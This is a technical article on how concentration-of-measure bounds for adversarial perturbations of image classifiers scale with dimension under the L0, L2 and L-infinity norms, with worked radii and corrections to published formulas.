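# How concentration bounds on adversarial perturbations scale with dimension in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms

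## What a concentration bound says and when it binds

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research on these examples deals with images. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after small changes to its pixels. The changes are visible in the smooth sky, but an attacker can hide them in the grass by altering only a small subset of pixels.

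Researchers have broken most of the defences proposed against such attacks. By 2018 several groups were asking whether the fault lay in how people train networks or in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Concentration bounds, which concern the geometry, are theorems stating that in a high-dimensional space almost every point lies close to any region that is not too small. A classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each label, so almost every input has a neighbour with a different label, whatever the classifier and however it was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. How serious the warning is depends on how far away that neighbour is.

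### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A digital image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If the numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. The dimension n is 784 for the handwritten digits in MNIST, 3,072 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels.

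A perturbation is the list of n changes that an attacker makes. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Its L0 norm is the number of coordinates that change at all (strictly this is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double it, but the name has stuck). Here are two perturbations of an image with only four coordinates:

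| Perturbation | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

Both perturbations have the same Euclidean length. An attacker who may change each coordinate by at most 0.3 can make only the lower one, while an attacker who may change at most two coordinates can make only the upper one. The budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, so it is defined only when the norm is specified.

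### Expansions and concentration

The ε-expansion of a region is the region together with every point within distance ε of it. Take the northern half of a globe of radius 1 and push its edge 0.1 past the equator, measuring along the surface. The expansion covers 55% of the globe, up from 50%. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, the same step of 0.1 takes the half-sphere to more than 99.5%. The formula that Shafahi and colleagues use for the share covered is

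at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to its equator. The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, and height above the equator is one such coordinate. At n = 1,000, a random point is therefore about 0.03 from the equator, and a strip extending 0.1 on each side contains nearly all of the sphere's surface. *Measure Concentration around Minimal Hypersurfaces* (2026) gives the standard name for this, the "fat equator" effect, and notes that it holds around any equator.

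An isoperimetric inequality extends the half-sphere result to the irregular regions that a neural network produces. It gives a lower bound on the size of the ε-expansion of any set of a given size. On the sphere, every set that fills at least half the surface has an ε-expansion at least as large as a half-sphere's, so the formula above holds for all of them. On the cube, the shape that expands least depends on its volume and on ε, so Shafahi and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the expansion without identifying that shape.

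A space has concentration of measure if the ε-expansion of any set of non-negligible probability covers almost all of the space, even when ε is small. The concentration function gives the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered when a set of probability at least one half expands by ε. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), this function usually decays on the order of exp(−nε²).

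### The argument in three steps

Suppose a classifier labels every point of the 1,000-dimensional unit sphere and gives some label, say "ox", to at most half of the surface. This is true of every label except possibly one, because two labels can't each cover more than half.

1. Take the region that the classifier assigns to all the other labels. It fills at least half of the sphere.
2. Apply the isoperimetric inequality to the ε-expansion of that region. At ε = 0.1 at most 0.42% of the sphere stays uncovered. The uncovered points are the safe ones: the classifier labels them "ox", and no step of length 0.1 leads to another label.
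3. Convert the uncovered volume into a probability under the data. Pictures of oxen are not uniform noise, and they might crowd into exactly the safe part. If their density is nowhere more than V times the density of uniform noise, the safe part holds at most V × 0.42% of them.

With V = 10, at least 95.8% of the ox inputs fail, meaning that the classifier already mislabels them or a perturbation of size 0.1 changes their label. With V = 1,000, the upper limit on the share of safe inputs is 424%, so the bound no longer guarantees any failures. It stops guaranteeing them when V reaches about 236.

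A bound binds at a stated budget if it guarantees adversarial examples for a positive share of inputs, and is vacuous otherwise. A vacuous bound is not evidence of safety, because a robust classifier may or may not exist in that case. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) applies the cube version of the formula to measurements from three sets of photographs and generated images. The guaranteed share comes out below zero because real image classes have an enormous peak density, yet the paper's attacks on classifiers for the same kinds of image still succeeded.

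### Starting from another class or from an error

Shafahi and colleagues begin, as above, with the complement of a class region. This complement fills at least half of the space whether or not the classifier makes mistakes, so the bound applies even to a perfect classifier.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) starts with the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If this set is small, with a probability of 1% for instance, the expansion takes two steps. The first expands the error region by ε₁ to cover more than half of the inputs, where ε₁ is large enough that expanding any set of at least half of the inputs by ε₁ leaves less than 1% uncovered. Suppose the first step left at least half of the inputs uncovered. Expanding that uncovered set by ε₁ would then leave out less than 1% of inputs, so it would have to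 reach the error region. Some uncovered input would therefore lie within ε₁ of an error, which contradicts its being uncovered. The second step starts from a set of at least half of the inputs and proceeds as before.

For inputs uniform on the 1,000-dimensional unit sphere, the formula gives a distance of about 0.09 for each leg. Reaching 99% of inputs therefore takes a distance of 0.09 from the complement of a class and 0.18 from an error region containing 1% of inputs. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million lengthens the first leg only from 0.09 to 0.16.

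A perfectly accurate classifier, however, has no adversarial examples, because there is no error region to expand. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows both cases on an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task exactly from the same unlimited supply of fresh data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only one million points, it again made no errors on the random test points, but it had adversarial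 examples, and more than half of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that a perfect solution allows.

A further difference matters more for anyone applying these results. Mahloujifar and colleagues measure every set by its probability under the data, so they don't need the third step and no density enters their formula. They must instead assume that the data distribution itself is concentrated, which is easy to prove for uniform noise and hard to establish for photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also work under the data distribution, but start from the complement of each class. They assume that a smooth function, a generative model, produces real images from random Gaussian vectors, and they use the concentration of the Gaussian to derive concentration for the images. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor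 L and no class has more than half of the probability, more than 80% of images have a perturbation of length 2L that changes the label.

### Which label the perturbed input has to miss

Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling, x the original input and x′ the perturbed one. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with.

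| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | A classifier that is right everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | has none |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | can have many |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | can have many |

The three coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge that both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier and a small perturbation.

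When the conditions fail, the definitions can disagree completely. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the true label of a string of bits depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always changes the true label, so a classifier that matches the true labelling exactly fails on every input under the corrupted-instance definition and on none under the error-region definition. A classifier can also look less robust under the error-region definition than under another. Suppose a rule answers "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, and the classifier's list has 100 features while the correct list has only 10. On random strings of bits, the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues give an average of 50 flips to change the classifier's answer, which suggests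 robustness, but an attacker needs at most 11 flips to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong.

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses the error-region definition, though an appendix proves a prediction-change version for any classifier that does not give almost every input the same label. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class the input came from, which is the corrupted-instance definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead classify Shafahi and colleagues' theorem as a prediction-change result. Both readings give the same numbers, because the two conditions are identical for a correctly labelled input and the theorem counts mislabelled inputs separately.

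The choice does affect what a binding bound means. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers every way of dividing the cube into labels, including the true labelling. So at any budget where the bound binds for every classifier, a share of the inputs lie within that budget of points whose true label is different, and truth proximity fails for exactly those inputs. Some of the guaranteed "adversarial examples" may be images whose true label has changed, such as a 3 that has become an 8. Fawzi and colleagues accept the same consequence for human vision. Under their assumptions, small perturbations fool people too, so if people are in fact robust, natural images do not come from a smooth generative model with many latent dimensions.

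### What to fix before calculating

Any radius derived from a concentration bound depends on five choices, and readers can't check a claim that omits one of them. The first two are the data distribution and the norm, since each combination of distribution and norm needs its own inequality.

The scale of the inputs causes the most confusion. Gilmer and colleagues state their result as a distance of order 1/√n, while Diochnos and colleagues report the same result as order √n. They can both be right because Gilmer and colleagues work on a sphere of radius 1, and stretching it to radius n multiplies every distance by n. Pixel values raise a milder version of the problem, since an L2 budget of 0.5 for pixels between 0 and 1 becomes 127.5 for pixels between 0 and 255. Only L0 budgets don't depend on scale, because they limit how many coordinates change and not how much each one changes.

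The next choice is the size of the starting set, which is one half for the complement of a class and the error rate for an error region. The last choice is the share of inputs to reach. Reaching half of all inputs, 99% of them, or at least one requires different radii. Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for the weakest target, the existence of a single vulnerable point in a class, and warn that such a guarantee can hold even when ε is not small. Their example is ε = √n in the L2 norm, the length of the cube's full diagonal, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other.

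Even a bound that binds at a modest radius guarantees only that a suitable x′ exists. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it may be computationally infeasible. Their definitions also give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the true labelling and the data distribution.

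## Calculating the L2 radius and how it changes with dimension

The 99% radius is the smallest ε for which 99% of uniform noise inputs lie within L2 distance ε of a starting set that fills half the space. On the unit sphere, this radius falls as 1/√n. On the cube, which contains the images, it is about 0.93 whether the image has 784 coordinates or 150,528. The scaling differs because the two results describe the same geometry in different units.

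### The sphere

Of all sets that fill half the sphere, a half-sphere expands the least, so we only need to find how much of the sphere lies more than ε beyond the equator. Each point has a latitude θ, its angle above the equator. On a globe, the points at latitude θ form a circle whose length is proportional to cos θ. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, they form a smaller sphere whose area is proportional to cos θ raised to the power n − 2. At a latitude of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the circle on the globe has 99.5% of the equator's length, but in 1,000 dimensions the slice at that latitude has only 0.7% of the equator's area.

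The uncovered share is the area of all slices above latitude ε divided by the area of all slices:

∫ cos^(n−2) θ dθ from ε to π/2, divided by ∫ cos^(n−2) θ dθ from −π/2 to π/2.

Because cos θ is never more than exp(−θ²/2), the upper integral is at most √(π/2) · exp(−(n − 2)ε²/2) / √(n − 2). The lower integral is at least 2/√(n − 2). Dividing one by the other gives

uncovered share ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 2)ε²/2).

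The formula that Shafahi and colleagues give, with n − 1 in the exponent, is correct, although this derivation gives n − 2. The exponent is easy to get wrong because the textbook version uses n for a sphere in n + 2 dimensions. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) removes this mismatch by proving that the uncovered share is at most ½ · exp(−nε²/2) whenever n is more than 2. This bound is stronger than both of the other versions, so it implies the formula with n − 1.

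Setting the uncovered share to δ and solving for the radius gives

ε = √(2 · ln(0.627/δ) / (n − 1)),

which is 2.88/√(n − 1) for δ = 1%. The table compares this with the sharper bound and with the distance that a half-sphere actually needs.

| Image size | n | Formula of Shafahi and colleagues | Formula of Aubrun and colleagues | Actual half-sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
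| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0074 | 0.0072 | 0.0060 |

Quadrupling the dimension halves the radius in every column. The choice of formula changes the radius by at most a quarter, so any of them is adequate for a rough estimate. These are distances along the surface of the sphere. The straight-line distance between the same two points is shorter, so the bounds also hold for the L2 norm. At a distance of 0.103, the difference is less than 0.05%.

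The last column comes from a Gaussian approximation. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has an almost exactly Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. The function Φ(z) gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Since Φ(2.33) is 0.99, a half-sphere has to expand by about 2.33/√n to cover 99% of the surface.

The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives a shorter argument for the 1/√n law that doesn't use the isoperimetric inequality. Suppose two sets on the sphere are at least an angle ε apart, and join each to the centre to make a solid cone. The midpoint between any point of one cone and any point of the other lies within cos(ε/2) of the centre, and a ball of that radius has only cos(ε/2)^n of the volume of the unit ball. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes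 of sums of sets, the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of the cones. The product of the two sets' shares of the sphere is therefore at most exp(−nε²/4). If one set fills half the sphere, the other has a share of at most 2 · exp(−nε²/4), which gives a 99% radius of 4.6/√n. The constant is worse, but it is easier to see why the bound depends on n. Volume in n dimensions scales as the nth power of length, so when n is large, a tiny reduction in length removes most of the volume.

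### The cube

The proof starts from Gaussian noise because the shape that expands least is known exactly there, while no equally simple shape is known for the cube. Among all sets with a given probability under standard Gaussian noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) expands least. Expanding a half-space of probability Φ(a) by a distance t gives one of probability Φ(a + t), regardless of the number of coordinates, because only the position of the cut along one axis matters.

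Shafahi and colleagues carry this result over to the cube as follows.

1. Draw n independent standard Gaussian numbers and apply Φ to each. Every result is uniform between 0 and 1, so the whole list is a uniform random point of the cube.
2. Check what the map does to distances. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, which is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Two Gaussian points at distance t therefore land at most 0.40t apart.
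3. Take any set in the cube with volume Φ(a). The Gaussian points that land in it have probability Φ(a) too.
4. Expand that Gaussian set by √(2π) · ε. It now has a probability of at least Φ(a + √(2π) · ε), and each of its points lands within ε of the original set in the cube.

So a set of volume Φ(a) in the cube has an ε-expansion of volume at least

Φ(a + √(2π) · ε).

For a set that fills half the cube, a is 0. Covering 99% of the cube requires √(2π) · ε = 2.33, so the radius ε is 0.93 for every n. For a class with peak density U, the share of safe inputs is at most U times the uncovered volume, as on the sphere.

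A better proof would not bring the radius down as n grows, as a classifier that reads a single pixel shows. Suppose it labels an image "dark" when that pixel is below 0.5 and "light" when it is above. For 99% of the cube to be within reach of the "dark" half, the radius must be 0.49, however many other pixels the image has. The radius is larger for a cut through the centre of the cube, perpendicular to its long diagonal. The position of a random point along the diagonal has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.29, at any n, and is nearly Gaussian for large n, so the 99% radius for this cut is 0.67. The largest radius required for any half-cube in high dimension therefore lies between 0.67 and 0.93. The proof is loose at step 2, because the map shrinks distances by a factor of exactly √(2π) only for pixel values near 0.5 and by more for darker or lighter ones.

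### An error in the published exponent

Anyone applying the cube theorem from the paper itself will run into a misprint. For a starting set of half the cube and a class of peak density U, the statement by Shafahi and colleagues puts the share of vulnerable or misclassified inputs at no less than

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The proof supports only

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The error is in the last line of the appendix proof, which replaces Φ with a simpler expression. The standard inequality for the tail of a Gaussian contains exp(−x²/2), but the appendix quotes it with exp(−x²). The paper's introduction and its theorem on the existence of a single vulnerable point both have the right exponent. So does the entry for the cube in the table of constants in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, where the uncovered share is at most ½ · exp(−πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel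 and colleagues point out the error in a footnote and use the corrected version.

For uniform noise, the misprint only reduces the 99% radius from 0.95 to 0.70. The corrected formula gives 0.95 rather than 0.93 because it approximates Φ, and the cruder version in the textbook chapter gives 1.12. For a class with a high peak density, the misprint can reverse the conclusion. With U = 1,000 and ε = 1, the misprinted formula guarantees that at least 70% of inputs fail, but the subtracted term in the corrected formula is 6.9, so it guarantees nothing.

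The bound is false with the misprinted exponent, so no proof can establish it. At ε = 1.5, it would limit the uncovered share to 0.77 in ten million, but the cut perpendicular to the diagonal leaves about 1.0 in ten million uncovered when n is large.

### Matching the units

The L2 radius shrinks with dimension on the unit sphere but not on the cube, because the typical length of a point stays fixed on the sphere and grows in the cube. Every point of the sphere has length 1 for any n, while a random point of the cube has length about √(n/3), which is 32 for a CIFAR-10 image and 224 for an ImageNet image.

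Stretching the unit sphere to radius √n multiplies every distance by √n, so the half-sphere radius of 2.33/√n becomes 2.33 at every n. That is also the 99% radius for standard Gaussian noise. The two radii match because the inequalities behind them are related, and *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* recounts that mathematicians first derived the Gaussian inequality from the spherical one. Any fixed number of coordinates of a random point on the sphere of radius √n become standard Gaussian noise as n grows. Nearly all Gaussian noise also lies close to that sphere. The same chapter proves that at most 1% of Gaussian vectors are longer than √n + 2.8. At n = 3,072, their typical length is 55.4 and at most 1% are longer than 58.2.

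The cube follows the same pattern. A random point in it lies about √(n/12) from the centre. A sphere of that size has a 99% radius of 2.33 · √(1/12), or 0.67, the same as for the diagonal cut.

The table compares the four cases. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation divided by n, so it measures change per coordinate. The sphere rows use the actual half-sphere distance. Using the formula of Shafahi and colleagues would change 2.33 to 2.88.

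| Inputs | Typical length | 99% radius | Radius relative to typical length | MSE at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | 1 | 2.33/√n | 2.33/√n | 5.4/n² |
| Sphere of radius √n | √n | 2.33 | 2.33/√n | 5.4/n |
| Standard Gaussian noise | about √n | 2.33 | 2.33/√n | 5.4/n |
| Cube | about √(n/3) | 0.93 | 1.61/√n | 0.86/n |

In every row, the radius falls as 1/√n relative to the norm of a typical input, but its absolute value falls only on the unit sphere. The MSE falls as 1/n where the typical size of a coordinate stays the same as n grows, and as 1/n² on the unit sphere, where the coordinates shrink.

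A claim that "perturbations of size 1/√n suffice" is therefore incomplete without the scale of the inputs. For example, the radius for the unit sphere at n = 3,072 is 0.052. This is about 18 times too small as an L2 budget for CIFAR-10 images with pixels between 0 and 1, for which the cube bound gives 0.93. The error grows with dimension, reaching a factor of 125 at ImageNet size.

Quoting only the constant 0.93 can mislead in the opposite direction, because an attacker who spreads it over more coordinates changes each one less. On pixels with 255 steps of brightness, a perturbation of length 0.93 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 8.5 steps for MNIST, 4.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for ImageNet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build this into the formula by writing the budget as an MSE of γ, so that ε² = nγ. The guaranteed share becomes

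1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

If γ and U stay fixed, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as n grows. This follows from the same cube theorem, but with an attacker's L2 budget that now grows as √n.

*When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, sets the L2 budget to κ√n, where κ is a constant, so that the typical change per coordinate stays the same across dimensions. The paper also gives a second reason, which is that the perturbation is then about as long as Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ, so a detector that measures only length can't tell them apart. With κ = 1/255, or one brightness step, the budget reaches the cube's 99% radius at about 56,000 coordinates, the size of a 137 × 137 colour image. Two papers could therefore cite the same theorem and report that dimension has no effect, if they hold ε fixed, or a decisive one, if they hold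 κ fixed.

### Starting from a small error region

The cube formula also applies to starting sets with less than half the volume. A region with 1% of the volume has a = −2.33, so reaching 99% coverage means moving from −2.33 to +2.33. This doubles the radius, from 0.93 for a starting set of one half to 1.86. The table gives the radius for other cases, and none of these radii depends on n.

| Volume of the starting region | L2 radius to reach half the cube | L2 radius to reach 99% |
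|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 2.16 |
| One in a million | 1.90 | 2.82 |

Here too, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the 99% radius only from 1.86 to 2.82.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the same effect on the sphere with a polar cap, the shape that keeps errors farthest from the other points. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface extends from the pole to a latitude of about 78 degrees. In 500 dimensions, it extends to within 6 degrees of the equator, where most of the surface is, so a typical point is only 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, from the nearest error.

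To test how close trained networks come to this limit, they also trained 60 networks on their concentric-spheres task in 500 dimensions, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. For networks that still made measurable errors, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and ran an attack from 100 points to find the average distance to an error. The distances were close to the best possible for the observed error rates, so the bound is also a good predictor of average distance on this task. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as the simple network with an ellipsoidal boundary.

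The prediction assumes that the error rate stays fixed as n changes. In a separate set of runs, Gilmer and colleagues found an average distance of about 0.7 at n = 100 and 0.18 at n = 500. That is a fall by a factor of nearly 4, while the 1/√n law predicts 2.2. These networks made too few errors to measure the error rate, so the comparison probably reflects a change in accuracy as well as in dimension.

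### A radius set by the noise in a class

Uniform noise is a poor model of a class of images. In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2019) instead assumes that the class distribution meets a condition with one parameter, a noise level σ. It must be possible to turn the class distribution into any other distribution by moving its probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ · √(2D), where D is the relative entropy between the two, a standard measure of how much they differ. Standard Gaussian noise meets the condition with σ = 1.

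The condition leads to a radius in a few lines. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier does not assign to the class, and let q be its probability under the class distribution, which is the error rate on that class. Let C be the set of inputs more than ε away from B, with probability u. Now restrict the class distribution to B, and separately to C. Turning one restricted distribution into the other means moving every point by at least ε. Going by way of the full class distribution costs at most σ · √(2 ln(1/q)) for one half of the journey and σ · √(2 ln(1/u)) for the other, because restricting a distribution to a set of probability q produces a relative entropy of ln(1/q). Hence

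ε ≤ σ · √(2 ln(1/q)) + σ · √(2 ln(1/u)).

Dohmatob's Theorem 2 is this inequality solved for u, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under attack. Once ε exceeds the critical value σ · √(2 ln(1/q)), robust accuracy on the class is at most

exp(−(ε − σ · √(2 ln(1/q)))² / (2σ²)).

With an error rate of 1%, the critical value is 3.03σ, and no more than 1% of the class has no error within 6.07σ. If the classifier makes no errors on the class, the critical value is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Like the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, it does not require a peak density. The theorem also bounds the average distance to an error, but the printed formula for this bound is missing a factor of 2 under a square root. The summary at the start of the paper gives the correct formula, σ · (√(2 ln(1/q)) + √(π/2)), which comes to 4.29σ at an error rate of 1%, compared with 3.40σ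 from the incorrect one.

Dimension affects the result only through σ, which explains the pattern in the table of scales. On the unit sphere, σ is about 1/√n. For the cube, the map from Gaussian noise shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π), so σ is at most 0.40 at every n. In the setting of Fawzi and colleagues, σ is at most L, the largest factor by which the generative model stretches distances. Dohmatob's general formula gives a looser bound on the cube, where going from 1% to 99% takes a radius of 2.42, compared with 1.86 by the direct formula. The general formula also applies only to the L2 norm and to distances along a curved surface, since the paper's L-infinity corollary, which divides the radius by √n, does not follow for every error region.

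For a Gaussian class whose coordinates are correlated, σ² is the largest variance in any direction, and this can stop the MSE from falling as dimension grows. For example, suppose each pixel in an image has variance 1 and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5, as if a shared brightness accounted for half of the variation. The variance along the direction of overall brightness is then about n/2, so σ grows as √n. A classifier that separates bright images from dark ones at the median brightness has a 99% radius of about 1.6√n. The MSE at that radius is about 2.7, regardless of image size.

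## Why the L-infinity ball is far larger and its bound is weaker

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every coordinate of an image by up to eight brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, the set of perturbations within this budget has more than 10^696 times the volume of the set within an L2 budget of 0.5, but its concentration bound is weaker. If the inputs are uniform noise and the starting set fills half the cube, the cube theorem guarantees that 89% of inputs lie within the L2 budget of that set, but only 53% within the L-infinity budget. The L-infinity bound is weaker because it must hold for every classifier, including one that uses only a single coordinate, and the extra volume does not help an attacker against that classifier.

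### Comparing the two balls

The perturbations within a budget form a ball around the zero perturbation. In the L-infinity norm this ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)^n. The L2 ball is round, and for even n its volume is π^(n/2) · ε^n / (n/2)!. Dividing one by the other cancels ε and leaves

2^n · (n/2)! / π^(n/2).

In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball of the same radius is the circle inside it, so the ratio of their volumes is 1.27. The ratio is about 400 in ten dimensions, 10^889 for MNIST, 10^4390 for CIFAR-10 and 10^342,243 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, an L2 ball would need a radius 27 times as large to match the volume of the L-infinity ball.

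The extra volume is in the corners. A corner changes every coordinate by ε, so its L2 norm is ε√n. A random point of the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of about ε√(n/3), because the squared change to a coordinate averages ε²/3. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the L2 norm is 1.74 at a corner, about 1.00 at a typical point, and 0.031 at the centre of a face, where only one coordinate changes.

### Why long corners do not guarantee success

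The L2 bound reaches 99% of uniform noise at a radius of 0.93. Nearly every point of the L-infinity ball at 8/255 lies farther than that from its center, and the corners are almost twice as far. These distances do not imply that an attacker with this budget must succeed on at least 99% of inputs.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the L2 bound guarantees only that some perturbation of length 0.93 or less works, not which direction it takes. If it lies along a single coordinate, the attacker may need to change that coordinate by as much as 0.93, and the L-infinity budget allows only 0.031. Even in a random direction, a perturbation of length 0.93 usually changes some coordinate by about 0.06, twice the budget. The corners of the L-infinity ball extend far from its center, but only in particular directions, and the classifier may not respond to any of them.

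For any perturbation, the L-infinity norm is at most the L2 norm, and the L2 norm is at most √n times the L-infinity norm. These two inequalities determine how to convert a statement about one norm into a statement about the other, and the conversion depends on whether the original statement is that an attack exists or that none does.

| Known fact about an input | What follows in the other norm |
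|---|---|
| Some perturbation of L2 norm r changes the label | Some perturbation of L-infinity norm at most r does |
| Some perturbation of L-infinity norm ε changes the label | Some perturbation of L2 norm at most ε√n does |
| No perturbation of L2 norm up to r changes the label | None of L-infinity norm up to r/√n does |
| No perturbation of L-infinity norm up to ε changes the label | None of L2 norm up to ε does |

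Concentration bounds show that an attack exists within a given radius. A perturbation's L-infinity norm is never larger than its L2 norm, so an L2 radius of 0.93 converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.93, or 237 brightness steps. Dividing by √n, which would give 4.3 steps for CIFAR-10, is valid only for guarantees of robustness.

### Two classifiers on the cube

The two classifiers used to test the L2 bound on the cube also show why the L-infinity bound is weak. The single-coordinate classifier labels an input "dark" if one particular coordinate is below 0.5. The brightness classifier labels it "dark" if the average of all coordinates is below 0.5, which cuts the cube perpendicular to its long diagonal. For uniform noise, their 99% radii in the L2 norm are similar, at 0.49 and 0.67.

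The classifiers behave differently under the L-infinity norm. For the single-coordinate classifier, a budget of ε moves the edge of the "dark" region from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε, so at 8/255 the region grows from 50% of the cube to 53.1%. Expanding it to 99% takes a budget of 0.49, or 125/255, regardless of image size. In an image with 3,072 coordinates, the attacker may also change the other 3,071, but this doesn't affect the label.

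For the brightness classifier, lowering every coordinate by ε lowers the average by ε, while the average of n random coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.29/√n. At n = 3,072, this standard deviation is 0.0052, or 1.3 brightness steps, and an ε of 3.1/255 is enough to reach 99% of inputs. Coordinates already close to 0 can't fall by the full amount, but this raises the required ε by less than 1%. The required ε is 6.2/255 at MNIST size and 0.44/255 at ImageNet size, so for this classifier the L-infinity radius does fall as 1/√n.

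In intermediate cases, the results depend on how many coordinates the classifier averages. The table gives results for classifiers that average some coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image and ignore the rest.

| Coordinates averaged | Share of the cube within 8/255 of the "dark" half | L-infinity radius for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 125/255 |
| 100 | 86% | 18/255 |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 5.5/255 |
| 3,072 | all but one or two points in a billion | 3.1/255 |

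The first three rows would be the same for an ImageNet photograph. Adding coordinates makes the attack easier only if the classifier uses them.

The same calculation works for any classifier that adds up the coordinates with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. Changing each coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The region on one side of such a threshold is a half-space. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the distance from a point to a half-space in each norm. If the weights form a vector w of Euclidean length 1, then

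L-infinity distance = L2 distance / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The divisor is 1 when all the weight is on one coordinate and √n when all the weights have the same size.

Most directions are much closer to the second extreme. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, calculate the average ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance for a randomly oriented hyperplane. They need this ratio because their method for measuring decision boundaries uses L2 distances, while the fast attack they use to find the boundary works in the L-infinity norm. Their theorem gives a limit of √(2/π), about 0.80, which can't be right because the L2 distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance.

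The proof loses a factor of √n because it treats the vector with every coordinate equal to 1/√n as having an L-infinity norm of 1. With the factor restored, the average ratio of the L2 distance to the L-infinity distance is about √(2n/π), or 44 at n = 3,072, compared with a maximum of 55. The ratio varies by less than 1 from one random hyperplane to another, so Burfitt and colleagues' argument that the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor still holds. On the uniform cube, a half-space with random weights has a 99% radius of about 3.9/255, almost as small as that of the brightness classifier.

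### What a bound for every classifier can guarantee

A randomly chosen half-space is easy to attack in the L-infinity norm, but a concentration theorem must hold for every classifier, including one that splits the cube in half along a single coordinate. At a budget of 8/255, that half-cube expands to only 53.14% of the cube, so no such theorem can guarantee more for every set that fills half the cube. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues already guarantees 53.13%. They prove it for all norms from L2 to L-infinity at once, using the fact that an L2 expansion always lies inside the L-infinity expansion of the same radius. They call the L-infinity version weak but add that some sets nearly match it. The half-cube is one of these sets, so a better proof could raise the guarantee by only a few thousandths of a percentage point at this budget.

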